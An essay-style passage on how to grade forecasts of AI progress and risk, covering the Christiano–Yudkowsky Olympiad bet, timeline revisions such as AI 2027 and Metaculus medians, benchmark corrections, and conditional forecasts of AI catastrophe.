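Christiano had given the last question 4%. He had fixed in advance which problem would count as the hardest, usually the sixth, but the third if that was combinatorics and the sixth was algebra. The rule mattered in 2024, when Google's systems solved the sixth problem, which was algebra, but not the third, which was combinatorics. The systems also took days. In 2025 neither company's model solved the sixth. Christiano gained nothing from being right about this, because Yudkowsky never gave a probability for it.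 If Yudkowsky had said 10%, Christiano would have gained 0.09 bits.

The market would resolve "yes" if either man acknowledged that an AI had succeeded. A reader of *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* later reported that it did, "with Paul confirming". Under the February 2022 terms, Yudkowsky had gained his bit.

### Discounting numbers that took little thought

In his post, Christiano originally said that observers who had trusted the two men equally should give Yudkowsky twice the weight after a gold, and Christiano 1.1 times the weight otherwise. One reader objected that neither man seemed to have put much effort into the question, and would use factors of about 1.05 and 1.005 instead. The reader would also shift more for a gold in 2022 than for one in 2025.

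Christiano partly agreed. He still endorsed the calculation in general, but moved the advice to a footnote and added that it would be reasonable "to just not update much one way or the other". The commenter who had described the bet between reputations gave another reason for caution, which was that each man's forecasts came from a few hours of thinking, while observers want to know whose model of the world is right.

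A simple model turns this into a discount. Suppose there is only a 25% chance that each number expresses the forecaster's general view, and that otherwise both views amount to 12%, halfway between the two forecasts. Trusting Yudkowsky's view then means giving a gold a probability of

0.25 × 16% + 0.75 × 12% = 13%,

and trusting Christiano's means giving it

0.25 × 8% + 0.75 × 12% = 11%.

The factor after a gold falls from 2 to 13/11 = 1.18, or 0.24 bits. Without a gold, it falls from 1.095 to 89/87 = 1.02. The reader proposed factors of 1.05 after a gold and 1.005 without one. These correspond to chances of about 7% and 5% that the numbers reflected the men's general views, so the two proposals are roughly consistent with each other.

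The discount affects the observer's later forecasts. Suppose Yudkowsky gives 30% on the next question and Christiano gives 10%. An observer who trusted them equally before the gold would have said 20%. After updating by a factor of 2 in Yudkowsky's favor, she says 23.3%. With a factor of 1.18 she says 20.8%, and with 1.05 she says 20.2%.

The two chances needn't be equal. Christiano had looked up old problems and medal thresholds, while Yudkowsky had spent less time on his number. If there is a 50% chance that Christiano's 8% expressed his general view, trusting him means giving a gold medal a 10% chance, and the factor rises to 1.3. A forecaster therefore loses more by being wrong if he worked carefully, which gives him a reason to say afterwards that he was only guessing. As with resilience, the judge should ask before the outcome is known how much thought went into a number.

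There was evidence beforehand that Christiano's probability of a gold was a poor guide to his wider views. He wrote in 2022 that he was testing an intuition about a field he had never worked in, and that the result would have little bearing on whether AI progresses smoothly. He also thought much of the chance of a gold came from luck, because an AI would have several contests to try and the problems in one of them might happen to suit a machine.

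Medals do depend on this kind of luck. Before the contest, Epoch AI (2025), a research organisation that tracks AI progress, noted that the gold threshold depends on how well humans do, and that four solved problems had been enough in three of the previous ten years. It gave a 70% chance of gold to AlphaProof, Google's specialised system for writing formal proofs, but the golds announced that July came from language models. Afterwards, Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argued that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, and that the sixth was much harder than anything AI had solved.

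Luck in the choice of problems doesn't cancel Yudkowsky's credit, since he could have been unlucky instead. But it weakens the link between the medal and the men's deeper disagreement, which the 25% in the model represents. Christiano didn't attribute the result to carelessness alone. Shortly before the 2025 contest, he wrote that AI's public progress in mathematics had been near the 90th percentile of what he had expected.

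### Several questions with one cause

OpenAI and Google solved the same five problems in the same week. Suppose Yudkowsky had given each company a 16% chance of gold and Christiano had given each 8%. Multiplying the two ratios of 2 would favor Yudkowsky by a factor of 4, or 2 bits. But suppose both men also thought that if one company succeeded, the other had a 75% chance, since their methods would be similar. Yudkowsky's probability for both golds is then 12% and Christiano's is 6%, so the right factor is 2. The second gold doesn't favor either forecaster, because both gave it the same 75% chance once the first had happened.

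By the chain rule, the judge should use the probability each forecaster gave to each result after learning the earlier results. Few forecasters record these conditional probabilities. When they are missing, a cautious judge can group the questions by what would cause a "yes" and count each group once.

Evidence can also be counted twice with a single question. The same commenter gave this as another reason for a smaller shift, since the Olympiad result isn't independent of the other evidence people have about Christiano and Yudkowsky. Someone who had already moved towards Yudkowsky because AI was improving faster than expected would count some of that improvement again if she applied the full factor of 2 after the gold.

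### Questions picked because of how they came out

Suppose Mara and Tom make forecasts about twenty dinners, and each time one says 67% and the other says 33%. Whoever is nearer the truth gains 1 bit on the other. If they win ten each, they finish level. But if a friend of Mara's remembers only five dinners, all of which she won, he will report odds of 32 to 1 in her favour, even though every forecast he quotes is real.

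The Olympiad forecasts had been public for more than three years when the question was resolved, so nobody picked the question after the fact. But people are more likely to retell the exchange because of how it ended. If four years had passed without a gold, Christiano would have gained 0.13 bits and the exchange would have received little attention. If observers hear about public disagreements mainly when the less likely outcome occurs, they will overrate forecasters who give higher probabilities to surprises.

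Selection can also happen before the outcome, when the forecasters choose a question. Yudkowsky named several things he considered more likely on Christiano's view than on his own, including the world economy doubling within four years before the world ends, and someone spending $10 trillion on training a single AI model. The two also looked for something Yudkowsky thought very unlikely, so that he could take the same kind of risk. They couldn't find a clean disagreement that would resolve, as Christiano put it, "before the end of days". That left a question on which Yudkowsky could gain a lot and lose little. Christiano later suspected adverse selection too, because Yudkowsky had picked the claim he most disagreed with.

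The remedy is to agree on a list of questions in advance and score both forecasters on all of them. Each side should propose some of the questions, because even a fixed list can favour whoever wrote it.

### Forecasts that change before the outcome

Christiano's snap judgment was that a gold by 2025 was out of reach, and early in the conversation he put the probability below 4%. Within a week he raised it to 8%, after looking at actual problems but without seeing any new AI results. A judge who used 4% would give Yudkowsky 2 bits instead of 1. Using 8% is fairer, because both men had a last chance in the post to adjust their numbers, and Christiano then said he wouldn't change his again.

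Later revisions create the opposite problem. In July 2024, Google announced that its systems had reached the silver-medal standard. Suppose Christiano had then raised his forecast to 40%, while Yudkowsky's only recorded forecast was still 16%. A judge who compared their latest forecasts would have given Christiano 1.3 bits more credit than Yudkowsky for the gold-medal result, even though that advantage came only from news released after Yudkowsky gave his forecast. The judge should compare forecasts from the same date, or average the credit over several dates on which both had a current forecast.

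A crowd can also get too much credit if its forecast is taken from a later date than its rival's. According to figures quoted in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, the median forecast for the year of the first AI gold was 2043 in July 2021, 2029 a year later and 2026 by July 2024. A comparison with Yudkowsky's forecast should therefore use the crowd's forecast from around the turn of 2022, not the one from just before the contest.

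### How many questions a ranking needs

A one-bit lead moves an observer only from even odds to 2 to 1, and a ranking at 2 to 1 will be wrong a third of the time. To reach 20 to 1, a forecaster must lead his rival by log₂ 20 ≈ 4.3 bits.

Suppose the rivals forecast many independent events, with one always saying 16% and the other always saying 8%, and that 16% is correct. On each question the better forecaster gains 1 bit with probability 16% and loses 0.131 bits with probability 84%, so he gains on average

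0.16 × 1 − 0.84 × 0.131 = 0.05 bits.

At that rate, he needs about 87 questions to build an expected lead of 4.3 bits. Luck could still put him behind, because the standard deviation on a single question is 0.41 bits, eight times the average gain. The average lead grows in proportion to the number of questions, while the standard deviation of the lead grows only with the square root of that number. After about 278 questions, the average lead is twice the standard deviation, and the better forecaster is ahead about 98% of the time.

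Larger disagreements need fewer questions.

| Correct forecast and rival's forecast | Average gain per question | Questions for an expected lead of 20 to 1 | Questions for the better forecaster to be ahead about 98% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16% and 8% | 0.05 bits | 87 | 278 |
| 60% and 40% | 0.12 bits | 37 | 96 |
| 70% and 30% | 0.49 bits | 9 | 21 |

These figures assume that each number fully expresses the forecaster's view. With the 25% discount, 16% and 8% become 13% and 11%, and reaching an expected lead of 20 to 1 takes about 1,500 questions. Collecting a few dozen careful forecasts is much easier than collecting that many careless ones.

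Shared causes also raise the number of questions needed to tell forecasters apart. If the credits from n questions have an average correlation of r, the questions are equivalent to about n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared superforecasters with subject experts on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, and found that the two groups performed about equally well overall. With a correlation of only 0.1, those 38 questions would be equivalent to about 8 independent ones, slightly too few for an expected lead of 20 to 1 even between rivals who always say 70% and 30%. The groups could therefore still differ in skill.

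## Grading forecasts of AI capabilities

The Olympiad question had a yes-or-no answer and a fixed deadline. Many forecasts of AI capabilities are about when a milestone will arrive or how fast a measured quantity will grow. Judges usually want to grade these forecasts before the milestone arrives, and forecasters have often changed their dates by then. A forecaster who moves a date later can seem to be admitting an error, even if they moved it only because time has passed.

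### What an uneventful year does to a forecast

Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance that an AI milestone will arrive within two years, and thinks its hazard (the chance that it arrives in the coming year if it hasn't already) is the same every year. The chance that the first year passes without it is then √0.5, or about 71%. If that happens, she should give a 29% chance that the milestone arrives in the second year. Her median arrival date was two years away at the start and is still two years away, so it has moved a year later on the calendar even though she made no mistake.

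Forecasters rarely know the hazard, which is the chance that a capability arrives in a given year if it hasn't already. If a forecaster thinks the hazard is equally likely to be 10% every year or 60% every year, she starts with a 51.5% probability that the capability arrives within two years. After a year without arrival, she favours the lower hazard by 9 to 4, and her probability for the remaining year falls to 25%. Someone who started at 51.5% with a known, constant hazard would fall only to 30%. The difference reflects what she learned about the hazard.

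She might also have been sure that nothing could arrive in the first year, for instance because nobody would finish building the necessary computers in time. In that case, she would learn nothing from an uneventful year.

| What the forecaster believes about the hazard | Chance within two years, at the start | Chance for the second year after an uneventful first | Change in her median date |
|---|---|---|---|
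| Constant and known | 51.5% | 30% | 1 year later |
| Constant, but either high or low | 51.5% | 25% | 2.5 years later |
| Zero in the first year | 51.5% | 51.5% | None |

All of these revisions are correct, so a judge who has only the two medians can't tell whether a forecaster revised well. But repeated postponement eventually counts against her. If she says "50% within two years" for ten years and the capability still hasn't arrived, the chance of that under a constant hazard was 1 in 32.

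The judge can start scoring before the milestone arrives. By the chain rule, the log score for a date forecast is the sum of the scores for each period through the milestone's arrival. If the first year passes without the milestone, a forecaster who gave that outcome a 71% chance gets −0.5 bits for the year, whatever happens later.

### A prior built from decades without success

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, applied this reasoning to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, and no more expensively. People usually date the field of AI from a meeting at Dartmouth in 1956, and nobody had built AGI when he wrote. His prior is "semi-informative" because it uses little more than this record and the amount of effort that went into the field.

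Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) explains the model as a sequence of trials, each of which either produces AGI or doesn't. The chance of success per trial is unknown, like Lena's chance of being on time, and a Beta distribution can describe an opinion about it. Davidson's "virtual successes" correspond to the parameter a. After n failures, the chance that the next trial succeeds is

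a/(a + b + n).

Suppose each year is a trial, there is one virtual success, and the first year had a 1-in-300 chance of success. After 64 years of failure, the chance of success is 1 in 364 in the next year and 4% at some point in the sixteen years from 2021 to 2036. If the first year's chance was 1 in 50 instead, these figures become 1 in 114 and 12%. The failures reduce the more optimistic forecast by a much larger factor, so a sixfold disagreement about the first year shrinks to about threefold.

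Davidson's central estimate was about an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, and other plausible assumptions gave estimates from 1% to 18%. The estimate depends on when the trials began and what counts as a trial. If a trial is a fixed amount of research or computing power instead of a year, a period of rapid growth contains many trials. The coming years then have more chances of success, and a year without AGI is stronger evidence that AGI is hard to build.

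A reader of *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* on the forum LessWrong called the prior useless, arguing that there was no clear-cut first trial and so no sensible probability for one. This is a good reason not to take the model's 8% very seriously. The objection matters less to a judge who wants to know how much a forecast should change because time has passed, since anyone who thought AGI might have arrived by now has to account for its absence. But the model leaves out nearly everything people have learned about what AI can do, so its 8% is a poor standard for forecasters who had that evidence.

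### Metaculus's date for weakly general AI

Since January 2020, Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) has collected forecasts of when someone will build, test and publicly announce a single system that passes a short list of tests. The table shows the crowd's forecasts made on several dates. The crowd gave a 25% chance that the system would arrive before the lower quartile and a 75% chance that it would arrive before the upper quartile.

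| Date of forecast | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | 25 December 2025 | 21 October 2027 | 30 March 2032 |
| 31 August 2025 | 9 January 2026 | 19 April 2027 | 5 June 2030 |
| 26 July 2026 | | 23 August 2028 | |

Between August 2025 and July 2026, the median moved sixteen months later. With a constant hazard, it should have moved only by the eleven months that passed, to March 2028. The extra five months might suggest that the crowd had become more pessimistic about AI progress.

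The quartiles suggest the opposite. In August 2025 the crowd gave a 25% chance of arrival in just over four months, another 25% in the next fifteen months, and another 25% in the three years after that. This resembles the forecast of someone who doesn't know whether the hazard is high or low. Such a forecaster's median should move later by more than a month for each month that passes without arrival. Interpolating between the quartiles gives about a 36% chance of arrival by 26 July 2026. Removing that 36% moves the median to the spring or summer of 2029. The crowd's actual median was 8 to 11 months earlier, so other news seems to have made the crowd expect arrival sooner.

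This calculation is less reliable if forecasters no longer believed the early dates they had entered. In February 2025, the lower quartile on Metaculus was already in late December, and it moved by only about two weeks over the next half-year. Encouraging news may have offset the passing of time. Alternatively, many people may have entered early dates and never revised them, in which case the calculation overstates how much movement to expect. The passing of time therefore explains at least eleven months of the move, and possibly more than all of it, and the two medians don't show that the crowd lost confidence in AI progress.

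According to Wiblin (2026), forecast timelines for transformative AI became much shorter in early 2025, after OpenAI released its first reasoning models, and then longer than before in the second half of the year. By 30 October 2025, the Metaculus median was 17 October 2027, six months later than it had been two months earlier. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, compared well-known forecasters and found that everyone who revised their dates between January and April 2026 moved them earlier. The medians of August 2025 and July 2026 don't show either change of direction.

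A judge can already give the crowd's August forecast a partial score. The forecast gave about a 64% chance that weakly general AI would not arrive by late July 2026, which scores −0.64 bits. A forecaster who had said 90% would score −0.15 bits, about half a bit better. The crowd could easily make up the difference if the milestone arrives soon.

### Grading the pace of AI 2027

In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and several co-authors published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of AI progress through 2027. In the scenario, AI takes over all coding at the leading company in early 2027. Within the year, AI becomes superintelligent, meaning much better than the best humans at virtually every cognitive task.

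A judge shouldn't treat 2027 as the median forecast of AI 2027's authors. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says the scenario's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they started writing. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reports that by the time the scenario was published, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. Several newspapers later compared the year the authors had considered most likely with the output of their new model, which the newspapers treated as Kokotajlo's view even though the model used Lifland's estimates by default. The Washington Post also compared that year with Kokotajlo's own new median. The most likely year in a forecast is often earlier than the median, because AGI could arrive much later than expected but not much earlier. These comparisons therefore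 made Kokotajlo's revision look larger than it was.

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated a pace for each quantity in the scenario. A pace of 1 means that the quantity changed as fast as the scenario predicted, and 0.5 means that it changed half as fast. For example, the scenario had a leading AI company valued at $500 billion in June 2025, and OpenAI reached that valuation in October. Counting from April, this took six months instead of the predicted two, a pace of about a third.

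The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The actual best was 74.5%, a gain of 2.5 points instead of the predicted 13. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion predicted.

Lifland and Kokotajlo concluded that progress on these quantities had been about 65% of the predicted pace. Averaging by category gives 58% to 66%, while weighting all 15 predictions equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. They preferred to average by category because 7 of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which they consider less informative than direct measures of capability. That reason is sensible, but choosing the weights before seeing the results would have been more convincing.

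The choice matters because Lifland and Kokotajlo also use the pace to forecast. They calculate that the scenario reaches full coding automation 1.75 years after publication. At 65% of that pace it would take 1.75/0.65 = 2.7 years, until about the end of 2027. A pace of 84% gives spring 2027, and 58% gives spring 2028. Stretching the whole scenario to the 65% pace puts the period from full coding automation to superintelligence between late 2027 and mid-2029, but this assumes that the pace will stay the same. Lifland and Kokotajlo expect growth in computing power and staff to slow down, so they move that period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

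One of the grades depends on which number counts as the stated prior. METR, a research organisation, measures AI systems by the length of the tasks they can complete, where length is the time the task takes a skilled person. Its 80% time horizon is the task length at which a system succeeds 80% of the time. This horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the forecasters' model that matched the scenario, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve they had published, which contained an error. Lifland and Kokotajlo report both figures. A judge should use 0.66 to grade the forecast that readers received, but 1.04 is more informative about how well the model described AI progress.

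A bad starting estimate also lowered the grade for uplift, the factor by which AI assistance speeds up work. The forecasters now think they overestimated uplift for early 2025. As a reply on the AI Futures Project blog explains, they hadn't yet seen a METR study in which AI tools slowed programmers down. Their estimate for late 2025 was therefore about the same as their original estimate for early 2025, as if uplift hadn't grown. In a reply to an assessment on Second Thoughts, one of them attributed uplift's very low grade of 17% mostly to this revision of the starting level, not to slow growth. The forecast of the level was still wrong, but a judge who reads 17% as a growth rate will underestimate AI progress.

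### Why the later grade was higher

In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (August 2026) put the pace at roughly 70–90% and used 75% for their extrapolation, which gives full coding automation in mid-2027. The apparent speed-up since February could be partly due to their dropping some old predictions, including those about benchmarks in mid-2025, where SWE-bench Verified had been a clear miss. A judge would have to calculate the February and August grades from the same set of predictions to separate faster progress from the effect of an easier set.

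The largest error in August was in the forecast of public attention to AI, which hadn't risen in the survey the authors had chosen. They wondered whether they should have picked a different measure, since AI seemed much more prominent than a year before. A reader of Lifland and colleagues' post trusted the survey more than that impression, because people who work on AI mostly meet others who care about it. A reply in the same discussion pointed out that AI doesn't improve faster when more people notice it, so the survey belongs in a grade of the scenario but perhaps not in a grade of its timeline. That suggests reporting the two grades separately. Dropping the item altogether would raise the measured pace by removing a result the authors already knew was their worst.

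A pace also can't represent events that may never happen, because it only measures how early or late events come. In the scenario's section on mid-2026, China's government merges the country's AI projects and gives them priority for computing power. That merger didn't happen, and Lifland and colleagues call the section more of a miss, though its estimate that Chinese models were about six months behind still looked roughly right.

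### Whether the first forecast or the revision earns credit

Kokotajlo and Lifland have published median forecasts on enough dates for a judge to follow their revisions. They forecast when AGI will arrive, in the strong sense of an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
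| July or August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

By August 2026, Kokotajlo's median was November 2028, close to where he had started, according to figures a reader quoted on the AI Futures Project blog.

No one can give the early forecasts or the revisions a final score until the milestone arrives. They may then deserve different grades, because a good first forecast wouldn't prove that the revisions were sound. If the milestone arrives in late 2028, Kokotajlo's forecasts of April 2025 and August 2026 will have been nearly right, and his forecast of January 2026 about two years too late. If it arrives in 2031, the January forecast will look best, and his return to 2028 will have been a mistake.

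Until then, a judge can examine the reasons for each revision. Much of the move to later dates came from rebuilding the forecasting model. The new version, described in *AI Futures Model* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), put full coding automation 3 to 5 years later than the old one, largely because it assumed a smaller speed-up from AI before that point. Correcting a model is to the forecasters' credit, but unlike updating on new evidence, it implies that the old model's forecast was wrong given what they knew when they made it.

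The move back to earlier dates had more to do with evidence. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) brought Kokotajlo's median for full coding automation forward from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. METR's time horizons had kept growing fast with new models, so Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the time horizon needed for full automation from three years to one, because one new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed him. Going from one year to three takes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at his new rate, so this judgment accounts for roughly a third of his revision. A judge can check the doubling times against METR's data, but can't check how impressed Kokotajlo should have been by the model.

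Kokotajlo and colleagues had partly committed to their August revision in advance. In the discussion of the April update, they said that a solid trend in coding uplift would predict full automation significantly better than METR's trend, and that revenue might work too. In August they added methods based on both. They hadn't said how far any particular result would move their forecasts, so a judge can't test the size of the revision as Tetlock did with his experts.

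All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. But the same people chose the inputs for each method, and they acknowledge that they might have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. The uplift method is also sensitive to numbers that nobody has measured well. Kokotajlo's simple version assumes that AI currently doubles coding speed, that the gain above normal speed doubles every five months, and that full automation corresponds to a 20-fold speedup. The gain must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 21 months and gives May 2028. If AI currently increases coding speed by only 4%, which he treats as a lower bound, the same calculation gives spring 2030.

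Lifland had allowed for mistakes of this kind from the start. In April 2025 the authors' model predicted a superhuman coder, a slightly stronger milestone than full coding automation, in December 2028. His own median was 2030 because he suspected the model had unknown errors, and he now thinks 2030 looks more accurate. His caution seems justified, since the authors did find errors in the model. But his forecast has to be scored against the outcome, not his later opinion, just as a forecaster gets no credit when a crowd moves towards her forecast.

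Kokotajlo's August forecast also shows why a judge needs more than a median. His median for top-expert AI had moved earlier, yet the reader noticed that his probability of such AI by the end of 2027 had fallen from 25% to 23%. Both changes could happen if he became more confident that it would arrive in 2028 and gave less weight to earlier and much later dates. If the 25% dates from April, the passing of time alone would have lowered it to about 20% under a constant hazard. If there was almost no chance of arrival during those months, it should have stayed at 25%. A judge therefore can't tell from the two-point fall whether new evidence raised or lowered his probability.

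The April and August forecasts aren't strictly about the same event, either. Since August, the authors have forecast what will happen if AI development goes as fast as technically feasible. Before that, they hadn't made clear whether their forecasts allowed for government intervention and other slowdowns. If such a slowdown now delays the milestone, they can fairly say that the condition for their forecast wasn't met. To prevent disputes, they would need to specify which delays count, since a chip shortage and a legal limit on using chips could have the same effect.

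### What experts and other forecasters got wrong

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts and superforecasters called LEAP. LEAP's *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* (2026) reports on a survey from 20 April to 11 May 2026, in which both groups expected AI to have a larger impact than they had expected nine months earlier. Assuming AGI arrives before 2100, the median expert put it at 2050 and the median superforecaster at 2047. AGI here meant AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation.

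The institute has also concluded that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. This criticizes the experts' shorter-term forecasts but doesn't by itself make their 2050 date for AGI wrong. An expert may think that AI will do well on tests long before it can replace professionals. If she considered rapid benchmark progress equally likely whether AGI was near or far, the likelihood ratio is 1 and she shouldn't change her date. As with Tetlock's reputational bets, a judge should ask her about this link before the results are in, because afterwards she could deny it to excuse her forecast.

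Surveys can also overestimate progress. Forecasters in a survey about 2025 expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified to reach 88% by the end of the year, but it reached only 81%. The same forecasters underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by a factor of about two. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* argues that overestimating benchmark scores shouldn't make forecasters as a group revise their views much, though some individuals should. People who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to predict higher scores, so the lower scores are stronger evidence against their views. Others expect it later because they think benchmarks are weak evidence of when it will arrive, so they have less reason to change their minds.

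Forecasts of task horizons have recently been too low. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) made predictions in mid-January, and by early March its figure for METR's 50% time horizon already seemed clearly too conservative. Small errors in an exponential trend grow quickly. Someone who assumes a doubling time of 5.5 months expects the horizon to be 4.5 times as long after a year, but if it doubles every 4 months, it will be 8 times as long. A judge should measure such errors in doublings instead of hours, because the forecast in this example is 0.8 doublings too low whether the horizon started at ten minutes or ten hours.

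The same author scored ten of his other predictions five months before the end of the year. Early scoring is harsh on people who predict that something won't happen, because only their mistakes can show up before the deadline. Suppose a forecaster gives each of ten feats a 10% chance of happening by the end of the year, and one happens in July. If a judge scores only that forecast, the forecaster's Brier score is 0.81. If none of the other nine feats happens by the end of the year, her average over all ten forecasts will be 0.09.

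### When the test changes after the forecast

A capability forecast often depends on a test whose makers later correct it. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* cites a review that found invalid questions in widely used benchmarks, from 2% of one set of mathematics questions to 42% of another.

Suppose a forecaster predicts that an AI will score at least 85% on a test of 100 questions, and it scores 80%. Reviewers then discard ten questions because the answer key rejected correct answers. If the AI lost marks on all ten, its corrected score is 80 out of 90, or 89%, and the forecast was right. But if the key had instead accepted wrong answers to those ten questions, and the AI got credit for all of them by memorising the answers from the internet, its corrected score would be 70 out of 90, or 78%. A correction can help or hurt a forecaster, and a judge can't tell which without looking at the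 discarded questions.

Grading errors can also limit the score. If correct answers are marked wrong on a sixth of the questions, a system that answers everything correctly scores 83%. A forecast of 85% can come true only if the system reproduces some of the errors, so a missed forecast is weak evidence of how capable AI has become.

The fair grade depends on what the forecast was about. If it was about the published score on a named version of the test, the correction doesn't matter. If the score was meant to stand for a capability, the corrected version is better evidence, and the judge should apply the correction to every forecaster and to the starting score. Forecasters can avoid the problem by naming the version of the test and saying what should happen if its makers revise it.

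Changing the test can also make the same AI look better or worse. When METR replaced its set of tasks in early 2026, the new set showed a faster trend than the old one, which was one reason Kokotajlo and Lifland gave in April for their earlier dates. They adjusted for the change when grading *AI 2027*. A judge can do this by comparing the results of models that METR measured on both sets. If their horizons were 1.5 times as long on the new tasks, a forecast of four hours on the old scale corresponds to six hours on the new one.

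Rules about tools, time, cost and the number of attempts need the same care, as they did for the Olympiad. Suppose an AI solves 60% of a set of problems with one attempt at each, and 85% when it can make ten attempts and submit the best. A forecast of 75% is too high under the first rule and too low under the second. If the forecaster didn't specify a rule, the judge should use the one that was standard for the test at the time of the forecast.

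AI can improve beyond what a test can measure. Lifland and Kokotajlo expect time horizons to become harder to measure as systems get more capable. In a typical run of their old model at the speed of *AI 2027*, the 80% time horizon reaches about three working weeks by the end of 2026. In a run of their new model adjusted to match the scenario, it reaches about a year by then. If the longest tasks in the test take people only a day or two, even a perfect score won't distinguish between these forecasts.

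## Judging forecasts of AI risk before they resolve

Forecasts of AI risk usually concern whether AI will cause human extinction, or a collapse from which humanity never recovers, by 2100. A judge grading one today can't use the outcome. The definition that Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues gave forecasters in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* counts a collapse only if the world's population stays below a million, or its yearly output below $1 trillion, for at least a million years, so even in 2100 a judge might not know the outcome.

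### Why nobody can collect on extinction

Suppose one forecaster gives a 20% chance of human extinction by 2100 and another gives 0.1%. If humanity survives, their log scores, where higher is better, are −0.32 and −0.001 bits. If humanity goes extinct, the first forecaster's score is 7.6 bits higher than the second's, but nobody will be alive to calculate it. A forecaster who cares only about scores that someone will calculate therefore gets the best score by reporting 0%, whatever she believes.

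Survival would also be weak evidence about which forecaster was right. After 75 years of it, an observer who had initially trusted the two equally would favour the second by only 5 to 4.

Christiano and Yudkowsky ran into this problem while discussing their Mathematical Olympiad forecasts, when they looked for other things to bet on. Christiano offered a bet on fast economic growth, suggesting a 25% chance that automation would cause four consecutive years of real growth above 10% a year before 2045. Yudkowsky would win once the end of the world looked too close to leave time for four such years. Christiano saw that this would pay Yudkowsky only just before the end, and on rather arbitrary conditions. Dropping the 2045 deadline would have raised Christiano's probability but made it even harder for Yudkowsky to win. Milder questions, such as whether anyone would spend $1 billion on training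 a model, would resolve sooner, but Christiano thought their results would at most modestly undermine a worldview.

Paying the worried person in advance solves part of the problem. Suppose Mara gives extinction within ten years a 20% chance and Tom gives it 1%. Tom pays her $100 now, and she repays a larger sum in ten years if they are both still around. If each could otherwise earn 4% interest, Tom expects to gain on average if she repays more than about $150, and Mara expects to gain if she repays less than about $185. These sums correspond to loans at 4.1% and 6.3% a year. A twentyfold disagreement about extinction therefore changes the interest rate by only about two percentage points, and Tom might ask for the higher rate simply because he doubts that Mara will repay him.

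### Saying in advance what a warning sign would mean

A judge can ask for a conditional forecast, which is a probability for the catastrophe on the supposition that some earlier event happens. Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance to an AI catastrophe by 2100. She thinks that a particular warning sign has a 30% chance of appearing by 2030, and that she would go to 20% if it did. By the martingale property, her probability without the sign, x, has to satisfy

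0.3 × 20% + 0.7 × x = 10%,

so x is 5.7%. If she says that the sign would take her to 40%, no value of x works, because the sign alone already contributes 12%.

In 2030 the judge can score her 30% in the ordinary way and also check how she revised her 10%. If the sign appears and she goes only to 14%, she has made 4 of the 10 points of movement she promised. If it doesn't appear and she stays at 10%, she has ignored reassuring evidence that should have lowered her forecast by 4.3 points. The second failure is easier to miss because no news prompts anyone to ask her about it.

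She will have learned other things by 2030, so the judge needs her forecast from just before the sign appeared. Her original numbers imply that the sign is 60% likely if a catastrophe is coming and 27% likely if it isn't, a likelihood ratio of 2.25. If other news had already lowered her forecast to 6% without changing this ratio, she should raise it to 12.6% when the sign appears, not to 20%.

A forecaster can pass this test with a badly wrong view of AI risk, because it only checks whether she updates according to her own account of what the evidence means. Two forecasters with opposite accounts can both pass and still disagree as much in 2030 as they did before.

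Asking about signs that would hardly change anyone's forecast is also a waste of time. The forecaster at 10% expects a log score of −0.47 bits on the catastrophe question before the sign resolves, and −0.44 bits once she learns whether it appeared, so the sign removes about 7% of her uncertainty. The Forecasting Research Institute uses this percentage to compare questions.

### The search for informative signs

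In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) looked for such signs by interviewing 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Most interviewees described a path of increasingly strong signals leading towards extinction, and said how far each signal would move their forecast. The researchers turned the answers into 75 questions with precise resolution rules. One question is whether, by 2030, AI systems will have taken over a country's administration to a harmful degree, for example by freezing the assets of at least 1% of its people for more than a year.

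Eight highly accurate forecasters, nearly all of them superforecasters, then gave conditional forecasts on these questions and on popular AI questions from two forecasting platforms. Among questions resolving by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as those from the platforms. The question about administration removed only 3.6% of a forecaster's uncertainty on average, compared with 0.3% for the best question from the platforms.

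These percentages come from what eight people said they would think, and they made some of the forecasts in under a minute. McCaslin and colleagues suggest checking from 2030 whether forecasters revise as they expected to. In the meantime, Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) lets the public forecast extinction along with four of the signs, and the series stays open until 2100.

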